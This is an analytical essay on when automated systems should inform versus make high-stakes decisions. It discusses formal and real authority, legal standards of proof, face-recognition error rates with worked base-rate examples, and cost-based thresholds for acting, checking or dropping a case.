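# When an AI system should inform a human decision and when it should make it: decision rights and evidentiary thresholds in high-stakes settings

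## Informing, recommending and deciding: the basic terms

Public bodies, courts, companies and armed forces use automated systems in decisions that can deprive a person of money, liberty or life. Such a system may inform an official, recommend an action, or make the decision itself. The choice among these roles matters because every such system makes mistakes, and a mistake in information shown to an official does less harm than the same mistake in a penalty notice. Lawyers, economists and engineers have each developed terms for part of the problem, and these terms overlap but do not match exactly.

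A hypothetical case at a benefits office illustrates where the terms apply. A claimant has declared earnings of £600 a month from a part-time job. The office's software compares this figure with the tax authority's record for March, which shows £1,200. She may have hidden half her income, or her February wages may have arrived late, giving her two months' pay in March.

Suppose the software only shows an official the two figures side by side. A more automated version scores every open claim for risk of fraud and ranks hers twelfth out of 4,000, so an official opens her file this week instead of next year. Another version adds a proposal that she repay £400 and pay a £50 penalty, above a button marked "approve". The most automated version issues the notice overnight and starts deducting money from her next payment, and no official looks at the case unless she appeals.

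In every version the software produces a machine-generated lead, an automated output that identifies a person or event as worth investigating. The penalty and the deduction are coercive actions, meaning acts imposed on a person against her will. In other settings, examples include a stop, an arrest, a search or an attack. A lead ought to be corroborated before anyone takes coercive action, which means finding evidence for the same conclusion that does not depend on the automated output. The claimant's payslips or a letter from her employer would qualify. Neither a second official who reads the same screen nor a second database that copies its figures from the tax record provides independent evidence.

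A decision right is the recognised authority to settle a question, and a person, an office or a system can hold it. While the software displays, ranks or recommends, the official holds the right to penalise the claimant. When the office sets the software to issue notices on its own, it hands that right to the software. Data protection law has special rules for a "solely automated decision", one made without meaningful human involvement. The ranking product leaves penalties to the official, but it determines who is investigated, so the claimant ranked 3,900th may never be contacted.

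Human review means that a person examines an automated output before it takes effect. An appeal against the overnight notice does not count as human review, because the office has already taken the money by then.

### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". An official who approves every proposal has formal authority, but she may not have real authority.

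Their model has a principal, who is the superior, and an agent, who works for her. They face a set of possible projects, and at the start neither knows what any project is worth. By spending effort the agent learns the payoffs with probability e, and the principal learns them with probability E. If the principal is informed, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the agent has proposed. If she is uninformed and the agent is informed, she accepts his proposal. Her expected payoff is therefore

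U = E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

where B is the value to her of her own favourite project, α is the fraction of that value she can expect from the agent's favourite, and g(E) is what it costs her to become informed. The middle term describes the cases in which the agent has real authority although the principal has kept every formal power. Some illustrative figures show how large that share can be. If an official has time to look properly into one case in ten (E = 0.1), and her subordinate has an answer in nine cases out of ten (e = 0.9), his proposal settles 81% of all cases. She settles 10%, and in the remaining 9% nobody knows enough to act.

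An uninformed principal in this model has good reason to rubber-stamp a proposal, because she may pick something worse if she overrules it. Her control shrinks as her workload grows, because she has less time to learn about each matter. It also shrinks when a decision is urgent. Aghion and Tirole give the example of outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they take no interest in it until it is finished.

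The argument applies to software only with adjustments. The model assumes that the agent's proposal is, on average, better for the principal than doing nothing. But a wrongful penalty is worse than no penalty, and the benefits official can always leave a claim alone, so the defence of rubber-stamping fails wherever the harm from bad proposals outweighs the benefit of good ones. The human agent in the model also has personal aims, such as easier work or a better career. Software has whatever goal its makers give it, and they may choose the wrong one. For example, a product built to maximise recovered money will propose penalties that a fair-minded office would not. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, treat the choice of a correct objective as an open problem. They adapt the 1997 model to an organisation that must give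 the final say to either a person or an AI system, and in their version this choice also affects how hard the person works.

Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, argue that a person's approval is meaningful only if she can inspect the relevant evidence and the objections to it, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation or pass it to someone else. Otherwise, the approval step risks becoming a formality. They write about research laboratories, but their conditions fit a benefits office well. To have real authority over the proposals on her screen, the benefits official would need to see the dates of the two wage payments and be able to request payslips. She would also need more options than "approve" and "refer to the fraud team", because whoever controls the list of options can shape a decision without having the right to approve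 it.

Law and policy writing often draws its main distinction between full and partial automation. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, illustrates full automation with a spam filter and partial automation with a bank employee who decides on a loan after an AI system has assessed the customer's credit. He points out that many risks of discrimination are similar in both cases. A computer's advice can seem infallible, the employee may lack the time or skill to judge the case, and following the advice may reduce the employee's own responsibility. Aghion and Tirole's basic model does not include this motive to avoid responsibility, which makes the problem worse because even a well-informed official can find it safer to agree. Neither work measures how often officials behave this way.

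### Four functions that software can take over

Engineers start from the work itself and ask which parts of it a machine does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide it into four functions:

- information acquisition, which in the benefits office means fetching the tax record;
- information analysis, such as comparing the figures and computing a risk score;
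- decision and action selection, the choice of a penalty or of no penalty;
- action implementation, which covers sending the notice and making the deduction.

Designers can automate each function to its own degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. The four products in the invented office move up the list one step at a time, but real systems need not. In one office, an official could read paper files and choose the penalty alone, then leave the notice and the collection entirely to software. In another, a clerk could type in every figure by hand and then send out whatever penalty the program chose. Both offices could truthfully claim that a person takes part in every case, but a person chooses the claimant's penalty only in the first.

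Parasuraman and colleagues judge a design mainly by its effect on human performance, and secondarily by the reliability of the automation and the consequences of the resulting actions. They think the choice of what to automate, and how far, matters because automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, and can give the operator new coordination tasks. An official who used to investigate claims and now approves or rejects proposals has a new job that may require different skills. The four functions are still in use, and Zheng and colleagues build on them to describe who does what in AI-assisted research.

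### Legal standards of evidence

An evidentiary threshold is how strong the evidence must be before the law allows someone to take a given action. Thresholds generally rise as the consequences for the person affected become more serious. The main ones are listed below, from weakest to strongest.

| Standard | What it asks for | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion (US) | Specific facts about a particular person; more than a hunch | A brief stop; a pat-down if the officer suspects a weapon |
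| Probable cause (US); "reasonable grounds" to suspect (England and Wales) | A reasonable basis for believing, or in England suspecting, that this person committed an offence | Arrest; in the US also search warrants |
| Balance of probabilities, in the US "preponderance of the evidence" | The claim is more likely true than not | Most civil judgments, including orders to pay money |
| Clear and convincing evidence (US) | Distinctly more than a bare balance | Compulsory psychiatric confinement, ending parental rights, removal of citizenship |
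| Proof beyond reasonable doubt | No reasonable doubt of guilt remains | Criminal conviction |

Reasonable suspicion is a low standard. The Alameda County District Attorney's Office (2008) calls it "probable cause lite" in a guide for police. The U.S. Supreme Court applied it to a simple machine-generated lead in *Kansas v. Glover* (2020). A deputy sheriff ran a number-plate check on a pickup truck, learned that the registered owner's driving licence had been revoked, assumed that the owner was driving, and pulled the truck over. Glover, who was both owner and driver, argued that the deputy should first have looked for corroboration. One check he suggested was whether the driver's sex matched the owner's, according to the American Constitution Society's *The Originalist Road Not Taken in Kansas v. Glover*. The Court upheld the stop even though the deputy had made no such check.

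Probable cause permits an arrest and therefore requires stronger evidence. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), an officer found $763 in a car's glove compartment and five bags of cocaine behind the back-seat armrest. None of the three men in the car would say who owned the money or drugs, and he arrested all three. The Court described probable cause as a reasonable ground for belief in guilt, specific to the particular person. It found that condition met because a reasonable officer could infer that any or all of the men knew about the drugs and controlled them. The opinion contrasts the car with a tavern in an earlier case, where police had a warrant to search the premises and the bartender but also searched the customers. Being near a suspect was not sufficient grounds for searching a customer.

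In English law, the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 requires a constable to have reasonable grounds for suspicion before searching someone in the street or arresting them. An arrest also requires reasonable grounds for believing that it is necessary. Suspicion is weaker than belief, so the English test for arrest is not the same as probable cause.

These police standards govern provisional steps, which a court can later undo. The remaining standards govern a court's final conclusions. The U.S. Supreme Court keeps the two groups separate, and repeated in *Pringle* that trial standards "have no place" in a decision about probable cause. The default standard in civil cases is the balance of probabilities. The Court justified this default in *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), a dispute over overtime pay, on the ground that the two sides then "share the risk of error in roughly equal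 fashion". American courts require clear and convincing evidence when a statute or the Constitution demands it, and in rare other cases where the government seeks "unusual coercive action" beyond an award of money or other conventional relief.

That phrase is narrower than "coercive action" as defined earlier. A demand for repayment is coercive for the claimant who receives it, but the Court applies the ordinary standard of proof to money awards. If the benefits office sued her for £400 in an American court, it would normally have to show only that she probably owed the money. If a prosecutor charged her with fraud over the same £400, the jury would have to be sure beyond reasonable doubt that she owed the money and that she had been dishonest.

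Courts mostly refuse to put numbers on these standards. The balance of probabilities naturally translates to anything above 50%, but in *Pringle* the U.S. Supreme Court called probable cause "incapable of precise definition or quantification into percentages" because it depends on all the circumstances together. The Court came closer to a figure in *Glover*, where it repeated that reasonable suspicion "falls considerably short" of 51% accuracy, but it did not give the minimum an officer must reach.

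Courts' reluctance to discuss percentages when assessing probable cause has a practical defence, since it lets judges weigh an officer's reading of an unusual scene. Goldberg observes in *Getting Beyond Intuition in the Probable Cause Inquiry* that police increasingly replace their own observations with test results from drug-sniffing dogs, facial recognition and DNA matching. Nobody can look up the error rate of an officer's impression of a particular scene, but a testing laboratory can measure the error rate of a face-recognition system. A court that declines to discuss percentages in such a case ignores information it could have had.

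### Evidence, decision and responsibility

The claimant's case raises three separate questions that arguments about automation often conflate: how good the evidence is, who decides, and who is accountable for the result. The gap between £600 and £1,200 is equally good evidence of fraud whether the software displays it or fines her for it. A senior official's signature does not strengthen that evidence if nobody has asked for the payslips. Strong evidence also does not create a right to decide. For example, a clerk who holds a signed confession still cannot impose a penalty that the law reserves to a tribunal.

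Neither of these determines who is responsible. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports that David Kaber of North Carolina State University notes the criticism that levels of automation "do not identify responsibility for system outcomes". A complete and accurate chart of which functions are automatic can still leave open who must repay the claimant. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that when an AI system makes decisions, an organisation decided to use it for that task, and that organisations often buy systems in which someone else has already made important choices. Zheng and colleagues warn of the opposite error, in which an institution holds a person responsible for outcomes that she could not meaningfully control. The official who approves every proposal is exposed to this error because her name is on the notice, while the people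 who decided that one month's mismatch should count as a sign of fraud may not be named in the file.

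## What an automated alert proves about a person

The weight an official should give a machine-generated lead depends on how often such leads are wrong. Face recognition is a good example because laboratories measure its errors and some police forces publish counts of their alerts.

### How a face search works

A face recognition search begins with a probe image, a picture of the face that police want to identify. Software locates the face and converts its features into a template, a list of numbers. It compares this template with those of known people in a database and computes a similarity score for each pair. Police choose a threshold, and the software discards every pair that scores below it. The remaining faces form a candidate list, with the most similar at the top. Without a threshold, the software returns the closest faces even if the person in the picture isn't in the database.

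Suppose the top candidate scores 0.93 and the screen shows a "93% match". This does not mean there is a 93% chance that the two pictures show the same person. The software normally computes the score from those two pictures alone, so the score would be the same in a database of 1,000 people as in one of 40 million. But the chance that the match is right also depends on how many strangers in the database might resemble the suspect, and the larger database contains far more of them.

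The scales also differ from product to product. London's Metropolitan Police uses a threshold of 0.64 for its live cameras and Essex Police has used 55, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested software that UK police plan to adopt and found that the best thresholds lay between 3,052 and 3,981. A score of 0.93 is easier to mistake for a percentage than a score of 3,500.

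A high score can also point to the wrong person. The volunteers in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of the software that UK police already use, included a pair of identical twins. Pictures of the two twins scored as high against each other as two pictures of the same person usually do. The software never mistook one twin for the other, but if only one of them had a police record, a picture of the other could produce a strong match to an innocent person.

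### Live scanning and database searches

In live facial recognition, cameras scan passers-by and software compares each face with a watchlist. An alert means a passer-by resembles somebody police already want to find. In a retrospective search, police have a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a shop camera, and search a large database for a name. The UK's Police National Database holds about 19 million custody photographs, and police search it about 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the tests on its software.

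Live and retrospective face searches call for different checks. According to Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, officers who receive a live alert must confirm that they have found the person on the watchlist. After a retrospective search, they must also find out whether the person named had anything to do with the crime. A false live alert affects someone walking past the camera, while a false database match affects someone whose photograph police already hold and who may have been nowhere near the scene.

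### Errors per face and errors per alert

Police in Western Australia ran a trial of live facial recognition from 22 June to 31 October 2026. After about three months they had scanned 905,117 faces and received 209 alerts, eight of them wrong, according to Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia*. The force reported the errors as about 0.0009% of faces scanned, but they were 3.8% of alerts.

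The Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* page lists the trial's final totals as 1,380,882 faces, 292 alerts and nine errors. The errors were 0.00065% of faces and 3.1% of alerts, or about one alert in 32. The force publishes only the first of these rates, which measures how likely the cameras are to flag a passer-by by mistake. An officer who receives an alert needs to know the share of alerts that are wrong, which statisticians call the false discovery rate.

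The false discovery rate depends on the base rate, the share of people scanned who really are on the list. If p is that share, h the chance that the system flags someone on the list, and f the chance that it flags someone who is not, then

false discovery rate = f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + hp]

The same formula applies to other kinds of alert. In the invented benefits office, suppose that 40 of the 4,000 claimants are hiding income, and that the software flags 90% of them and 5% of the honest claimants. It flags 36 people who are hiding income and 198 who are not, so 85% of its alerts are wrong, even though it does not flag 95% of honest claimants.

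The Western Australian trial shows how much location can matter. At the Perth Royal Show, police scanned 223,749 faces and received 15 alerts, about one per 15,000 faces, compared with one per 4,700 across the whole trial. The force does not say how many of the 15 were wrong. If errors occurred there at the trial's average rate per face, one or two of the alerts would have been wrong, a false discovery rate of about 10%.

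London's alerts were wrong less often than Western Australia's. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 live alerts in 2024–25 were true, so about 0.5% were wrong. POST gives the false-positive rate as 0.0003%. If that is a share of faces scanned, Western Australia's errors were roughly twice as common per face but six times as common per alert. Most of the per-alert gap would come from London having more true alerts per face scanned, which could reflect a longer watchlist or differences in where the cameras were used.

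The Western Australian totals do not show how many people on the list walked past unnoticed, so nobody can work out the system's hit rate from them. The page calls the similarity threshold "conservative" without giving its value, and it does not break down the nine errors by race, sex or age. Eight of the ten people whom London's system wrongly flagged were black, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. That proportion is worrying, but ten cases are few, and calculating an error rate for each group would also require the number of people from that group who passed the cameras.

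A correct alert does not establish that someone has committed a new offence. Exactly half of the 292 alerts led to registered sex offenders, with whom officers then spoke, and the trial produced 122 arrests. Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026) reports the police commissioner's statement that none of the nine people wrongly flagged was arrested. It also quotes Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia, who argues that the true error rate will be known only after the courts have dealt with the 122 people arrested. He is right that the per-face figure makes the system look better than it is, but convictions don't measure how often the cameras misidentify people, because a court can acquit someone they identified correctly.

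### A search of 40 million photographs

A large database creates a different problem, because each search gives the software millions of chances to find a lookalike. The following figures are hypothetical.

Police search 40 million images for the person in a shop-camera picture. There is a 70% chance that the offender is in the database, and a 90% chance that the software returns him if he is, so he appears on the candidate list with probability 0.63. At the chosen threshold, the software makes one false match per million comparisons. It therefore returns 40 wrong people on average, and the share of candidates who are the offender is

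0.63 / (0.63 + 40) = 1.6%

In this example, a higher threshold turns a nearly worthless name into a useful lead, with only a small loss in the chance of finding the offender. If police raise the threshold until false matches fall to one per 100 million comparisons, the software misses the offender more often. It returns him 80% of the time if he is in the database, so the overall probability of finding him is 0.56. The expected number of false candidates drops to 0.4, and the share of candidates who are the offender rises to 0.56 / 0.96, or 58%.

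Both results are averages over many searches and treat all candidates as interchangeable, but real candidates have ranks and scores that an investigator can learn from. The length of the list also matters. If the stricter search returns exactly one name, the chance that it is correct is about 76%, because the average no longer includes searches that return several names, most of them wrong.

### Adding a witness

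Further evidence can strengthen a lead, and a likelihood ratio measures how much. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the candidate is the offender, divided by the probability of seeing it if he is not. Multiplying the prior odds that he is the offender by this ratio gives the updated odds.

The stricter search gives odds of 0.56 to 0.4, or 1.4 to 1, that a candidate is the offender. Suppose a shop assistant saw the offender and identifies the candidate independently of the software. If she would do so 75% of the time when he is guilty and 7.5% when he is innocent, the likelihood ratio is 10. Multiplying the odds by 10 gives 14 to 1, a probability of 93%. Unlike the "93% match" on the screen, this figure is the probability that the candidate is the offender, but it is accurate only if the assumptions behind it are.

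The same witness adds much less if police put the software's candidate in a line-up and ask her to choose. An innocent candidate is in that line-up because he looks like the offender, and she may well pick him for the same reason. If she would pick an innocent lookalike half the time, the ratio falls to 75% divided by 50%, or 1.5. The odds then rise only to 2.1 to 1, a probability of 68%, but investigators who treat her answer as independent would put the probability at 93%. Eurasia Review makes this argument without numbers, on the grounds that the computer's choice helped to determine whom the witness considered.

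Even an independent witness's identification cannot make up for a poor search. If the list contains 40 false candidates, an identification with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises the chance that the identified candidate is the offender from 1.6% to about 14%.

### Tests of the UK's national database

The National Physical Laboratory tested the software behind the Police National Database, version 5.5 of a Cognitec product, to measure how these errors vary with the threshold. It recruited 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets, and mixed their photographs with about 180,000 custody images. It then ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not.

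With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. That result applies only when the person is in the database. The table gives the share of searches that returned the right person when that person was in the database, and the share that returned at least one wrong person when the right person was absent.

| Threshold | Right person returned | Wrong person returned: everyone | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
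|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false-match rate was 4.0% in searches for Asian people and 5.5% for black people, against 0.04% for white people. Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false matches, but the share of volunteers in the database whom the software found then differed by race: 98% of Asian, 91% of white and 87% of black volunteers.

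The laboratory also calculated who would wrongly appear at the top of the list if the people in the probe images had the same demographic mix as recent arrests in England and Wales. At a threshold of 0.70, black women would make up 9% of these false top candidates, although they accounted for only about 1% of the arrests used in the calculation. White men accounted for 69% of the arrests and would make up 29% of the false top candidates.

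Real searches are harder than these tests because most of the volunteers' pictures were sharp and well framed, and because the Police National Database is about a hundred times larger than the test database, which creates more chances for a false match at any given threshold. The same caution applies to Idemia's replacement software, which made no errors on the same pictures at thresholds between 3,052 and 3,981. The government plans to make it available to police in 2027, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*.

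The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs an ongoing evaluation of "one-to-many" searches, which compare one face with a whole database. Eurasia Review notes that performance in this evaluation varies with the algorithm, the test conditions and the demographic group, so a good result for one product is not evidence that another works well. POST reports that the error rate of live recognition can increase by up to 9.3% outside a testing environment, a figure that Biometric Update traces to NIST results. Western Australia's police cite NIST and the National Physical Laboratory as evidence of accuracy but acknowledge that the good results came from "controlled environments".

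Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that UK police chiefs learned of the bias in the Cognitec software in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the UK's forces, raised the threshold enough to reduce the bias significantly, then reversed the change when forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. Wilding and Boffey date the reversal to the month after the increase. But according to the policing inspectorate, as reported in Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, the council told chief constables about the higher threshold in November 2024 and lowered it later that month.

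At the higher threshold, the share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. It is hard to tell how many useful leads police lost. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 reduced the rate of correct matches by only seven percentage points, so many of the leads that disappeared may have been false. But blurred street-camera pictures can produce low scores for the right person too, so forces may also have lost many good leads. They could have found out by recording which leads proved correct, but the inspectorate found that forces often lacked the information to judge how effectively they used these searches.

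The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. But the Home Office's summary puts the chance of returning a true match at over 99% at the "operational setting", which suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower on the laboratory's figures. At those thresholds, at least one in ten searches for a black woman who was not in the test database returned somebody else.

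## How certain to be before acting: the costs of each error

The stricter face search and the independent witness together gave a 93% probability that the candidate was the offender. Whether that is enough to arrest him depends on how much worse it is to arrest an innocent man than to leave the offender free.

### A threshold from two costs

Let p be the probability that a person did what the alert suggests. Let C be the cost of acting against someone who did not do it, and M the cost of failing to act against someone who did. If correct decisions cost nothing, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)C and doing nothing has an expected cost of pM. Acting is cheaper when (1 − p)C is less than pM, which rearranges to

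p > C / (C + M)

If a wrongful penalty is nine times as bad as a missed one, then C = 9, M = 1 and the threshold is 0.90. The threshold depends only on the ratio of C to M, so nobody has to value either error in pounds. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, the balance of probabilities.

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, explains the gap between civil and criminal proof in the same way. Society considers it considerably worse to punish an innocent defendant than to let a guilty one go but, in her view, only slightly worse to make the wrong person pay compensation than to leave an injured person without any. In a survey she cites, almost a third of judges said proof beyond reasonable doubt requires a probability of 100%, and over two-thirds said 95% or less. By the formula, a threshold of 95% implies that a wrongful conviction is 19 times as bad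 as a wrongful acquittal. A threshold of 100% would rule out practically every conviction, since evidence is never that good.

### Checking before acting

At 93%, the face-search candidate is above the 90% threshold, so with the harms of each error weighted this way, police should arrest him. But they could also find out more first.

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out when a pattern recognition system should reject an item, or decline to classify it. Rejected items typically go to a slower procedure, such as sorting by hand. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* states that, under Chow's cost model, the system should reject an item whenever the expected loss from classifying it exceeds the cost of rejecting it.

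An office can treat an enquiry as its reject option. Suppose that asking a claimant for payslips costs 0.2, on a scale where a missed penalty costs 1 and a wrongful one costs 9, and that the payslips settle the matter. If p is the probability that a penalty is warranted, penalising her at once has a lower expected cost than asking only if 9(1 − p) is below 0.2, which requires p to exceed 0.978. Dropping the case has a lower expected cost than asking only if p is below 0.20. Between those two values, the office should ask. In general, if an enquiry costs k, a wrongful penalty costs C and a missed one costs M, the office should ask when p is between k/M and 1 − k/C.

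| Cost of the enquiry | Drop the case below | Act at once above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.944 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.978 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.994 |

An office needs to be more certain before acting without a check when the check costs less. If it can get a payslip by sending one message, it needs more certainty to act without one than if it had to send an inspector. The lower boundary, below which the office should leave a claimant alone, also falls, so weaker leads become worth checking. A claimant flagged by the invented fraud software has a 15% chance of hiding income. If the check costs 0.2, the office should leave her alone, but if it costs 0.05, the office should ask for her payslips.

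If an enquiry costs 0.2, police should check the alibi of the candidate who is 93% likely to be the culprit before arresting him. Checking also protects them from miscalculating that probability. If the witness had picked him from a line-up that the software helped to create, the true probability would be 68%, but investigators who overlooked this would still believe it was 93%. They would check his alibi at either figure, whereas without that option they would arrest him even though 68% is too low to justify it.

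Errors in the estimated probabilities still cause wrong decisions near the boundaries. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of item. The paper's experiments used remote-sensing images, but an office could use the same approach. If its software tends to overstate the probability of fraud, the office could raise the boundary for immediate penalties and leave the other unchanged.

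### Urgency and unreliable checks

Delay matters if a guilty person can do more harm, or disappear, during the enquiry. Suppose delay costs 0.5 if the person is guilty. The expected cost of an enquiry is then 0.2 + 0.5p, and enquiry is the best choice only when p is between 0.40 and 0.926. If delay costs more than about 0.78, enquiry is never the best choice and the threshold for acting returns to 0.90.

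Urgency of this kind can justify skipping a check, but acting on a 60% suspicion would require a larger M. If missing a guilty person were as bad as harming an innocent one, the threshold would be 0.5 however much time the police had. "There is no time to check" is therefore a different argument from "the danger is too great to wait for certainty," and an official who relies on the second needs evidence about the danger.

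Checks can also give the wrong answer. Suppose an enquiry confirms the suspicion for 90% of guilty people but also for 10% of innocent people, and the office acts on the result. An enquiry that costs 0.2 is now worth making only when the probability of guilt is between 0.61 and 0.96. Below 0.61, too many people are innocent, and the office would penalise a tenth of those innocent people at a cost of 9 each. The claimant with a 15% chance of hiding income would still be only 61% likely to be hiding it after this enquiry had confirmed the suspicion.

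### Steps of rising severity

The costs and the threshold differ for each step officials can take. In the table, M is always 1 and the values of C are invented.

| Step | Cost if the person is innocent | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A written query | 0.1 | 9% |
| A brief stop | 0.5 | 33% |
| An arrest | 3 | 75% |
| Weeks in detention | 19 | 95% |

No single cut-off suits all four. If police used 33% for everything, up to two-thirds of the people they detained could be innocent. If they used 95% for everything, they could not send a letter to someone who was 90% likely to be the offender. Software that divides its results into "match" and "no match" has one cut-off. Officers who treat every match alike therefore act as if the harm of targeting an innocent person, relative to the harm of failing to act against the offender, were the same for questioning as for imprisonment.

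A similarity score is not a probability, so police would first have to work out how likely a match with that score is to be correct in the kind of search they ran, then compare that probability with the threshold for the step they are considering. The threshold that UK police chiefs raised and then lowered in 2024 determines which names detectives see. A low setting may be reasonable if detectives investigate every name before doing anything else, but it would be dangerous if officers arrested people based on the list.

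The value of M for any step depends on what else the police could do. If they can interview a suspect by appointment, they lose little by not arresting him. If M for the arrest falls from 1 to 0.25, the threshold rises from 75% to 92%, although the evidence and the harm of a wrongful arrest are unchanged. The English rule that an arrest must be necessary has a similar effect, because it makes officers consider the alternatives.

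### Whose losses count

The claimant bears most of the cost of a wrongful penalty, C. The office bears the cost of the enquiry, but may bear little of C unless she appeals. Suppose it counts only its own expense in handling appeals and puts C at 0.5 instead of 9. If an enquiry still costs 0.2, the office will penalise people without checking whenever p exceeds 0.60, compared with 0.978 when her losses count in full. It could arrive at the lower threshold without malice or faulty arithmetic, just by leaving out her rent arrears.

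For this reason, neither the office nor its software supplier should make the final decision on C and M. A legislature, or a regulator answerable to it, is better placed to weigh the losses of wrongly accused claimants against those of taxpayers. It could set the ratio between C and M for each kind of penalty, rather than for every product, and require the office to publish the thresholds it derives from that ratio. People will disagree about the ratio, but a default setting in purchased software also implies one, and nobody gets the chance to dispute it.

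Kaplow (2011), in *Burden of Proof*, asks how strong the evidence should have to be to maximise social welfare, taking into account how the rule affects people who have not yet decided what to do. A weaker evidence requirement deters more harmful acts, but it also makes mistaken findings of liability more likely, which he says will tend to "chill desirable behavior".

Suppose the benefits office imposes a penalty of £1,000. Under a lax standard of proof, it penalises 60% of claimants who hide income and 5% of honest claimants who take irregular work, so the expected penalties are £600 and £50. Under a strict standard, it penalises 50% and 1%, so they fall to £500 and £10. The strict standard therefore makes hiding income worthwhile for anyone who would gain between £500 and £600 from it, and irregular work worthwhile for honest claimants who would gain between £10 and £50. The better standard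 depends on how many people are in each group, how much harm the extra fraud does and how much good the extra work does.

The probability that a particular claimant is guilty does not appear in this comparison, so Kaplow concludes that the factors determining the best proof requirement are "almost entirely distinct" from those behind the traditional standards. He is right that a threshold chosen one case at a time ignores its effect on everyone else. But an office would struggle to apply his approach, because it has no record of the shifts that honest claimants turned down. Some innocent people also cannot avoid a false match by acting differently, such as a man who looks like a shoplifter. His wrongful arrest is a harm even if it changes nobody's behaviour.

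### Whether a probability can ever be enough

In all of these calculations, a high enough probability justifies a penalty, whatever evidence it comes from. Many lawyers and philosophers object to this. Cohen (1977), in *The Probable and the Provable*, imagines a rodeo with 1,000 people in the seats, of whom 499 paid. There were no tickets, and no witness can say whether a particular spectator paid or climbed the fence. The probability that he did not pay is 0.501, so on the balance of probabilities the organisers should win the admission money from him. They could use the same argument to win it from every spectator, including the 499 who paid.

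*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) compares two versions of a case about a bus that causes harm. In one, a witness who is right about 70% of the time identifies it as a Blue Bus Company bus, and a court will accept her evidence. In the other, the only evidence is that the company owns 70% of the buses in the area, and a court will typically refuse to find against the company, even though the probability is the same.

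*When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, by the philosopher Martin Smith, describes the real case behind this example. In 1941 a bus forced a Massachusetts driver into a parked car. She could not identify the bus, but only one company operated a line on that street. Her claim failed, and the state's highest court held that "mathematical chances" somewhat in her favour were not enough.

Raising C does not remove the difficulty. Smith describes a riot in which 100 people carry televisions out of a shop and only one has paid. Police catch Joe with a television and know nothing else about him. The probability that he is a thief is 0.99, above even the 0.978 threshold for acting without an enquiry, yet convicting him seems plainly wrong.

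Thomson thinks the evidence lacks a causal connection to the defendant's guilt. In her version of the bus case, a taxi causes a crash in a town where six cabs in ten belong to Red Cab. If a witness says the taxi looked red, the taxi's being red would explain her testimony. Red Cab's share of the town's taxis has no such link to the crash. A court that relied on market share would be right only by luck, and Thomson is sympathetic to the view that imposing liability on that basis is unjust. She does not claim that witnesses are more accurate than statistics, and she accepts some statistical evidence. A lopsided workforce, for example, can be evidence that a firm intends to discriminate, and that intention would also explain why it rejected a particular applicant.

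Enoch and colleagues rely instead on "sensitivity". A finding is sensitive if the court would most probably not have made it had it been false. If another company's bus had caused the harm, the witness would probably not have named Blue Bus, but Blue Bus would still own 70% of the buses. They do not think courts should value sensitivity for its own sake. They would rather their children live under a criminal justice system that convicts fewer innocent people, even if its reasoning were philosophically inferior.

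Their practical argument is about incentives. Suppose John is outside a stadium where 98% of the crowd got in without paying, and he knows that courts convict on that figure alone. He will be convicted whether or not he buys a ticket, so the law gives him no reason to buy one. The argument is weaker for an offence that happens only if he commits it, because if he refrains there is nothing to charge him with. Enoch and colleagues accept that courts should treat statistical evidence like any other evidence where incentives give no reason to distrust it.

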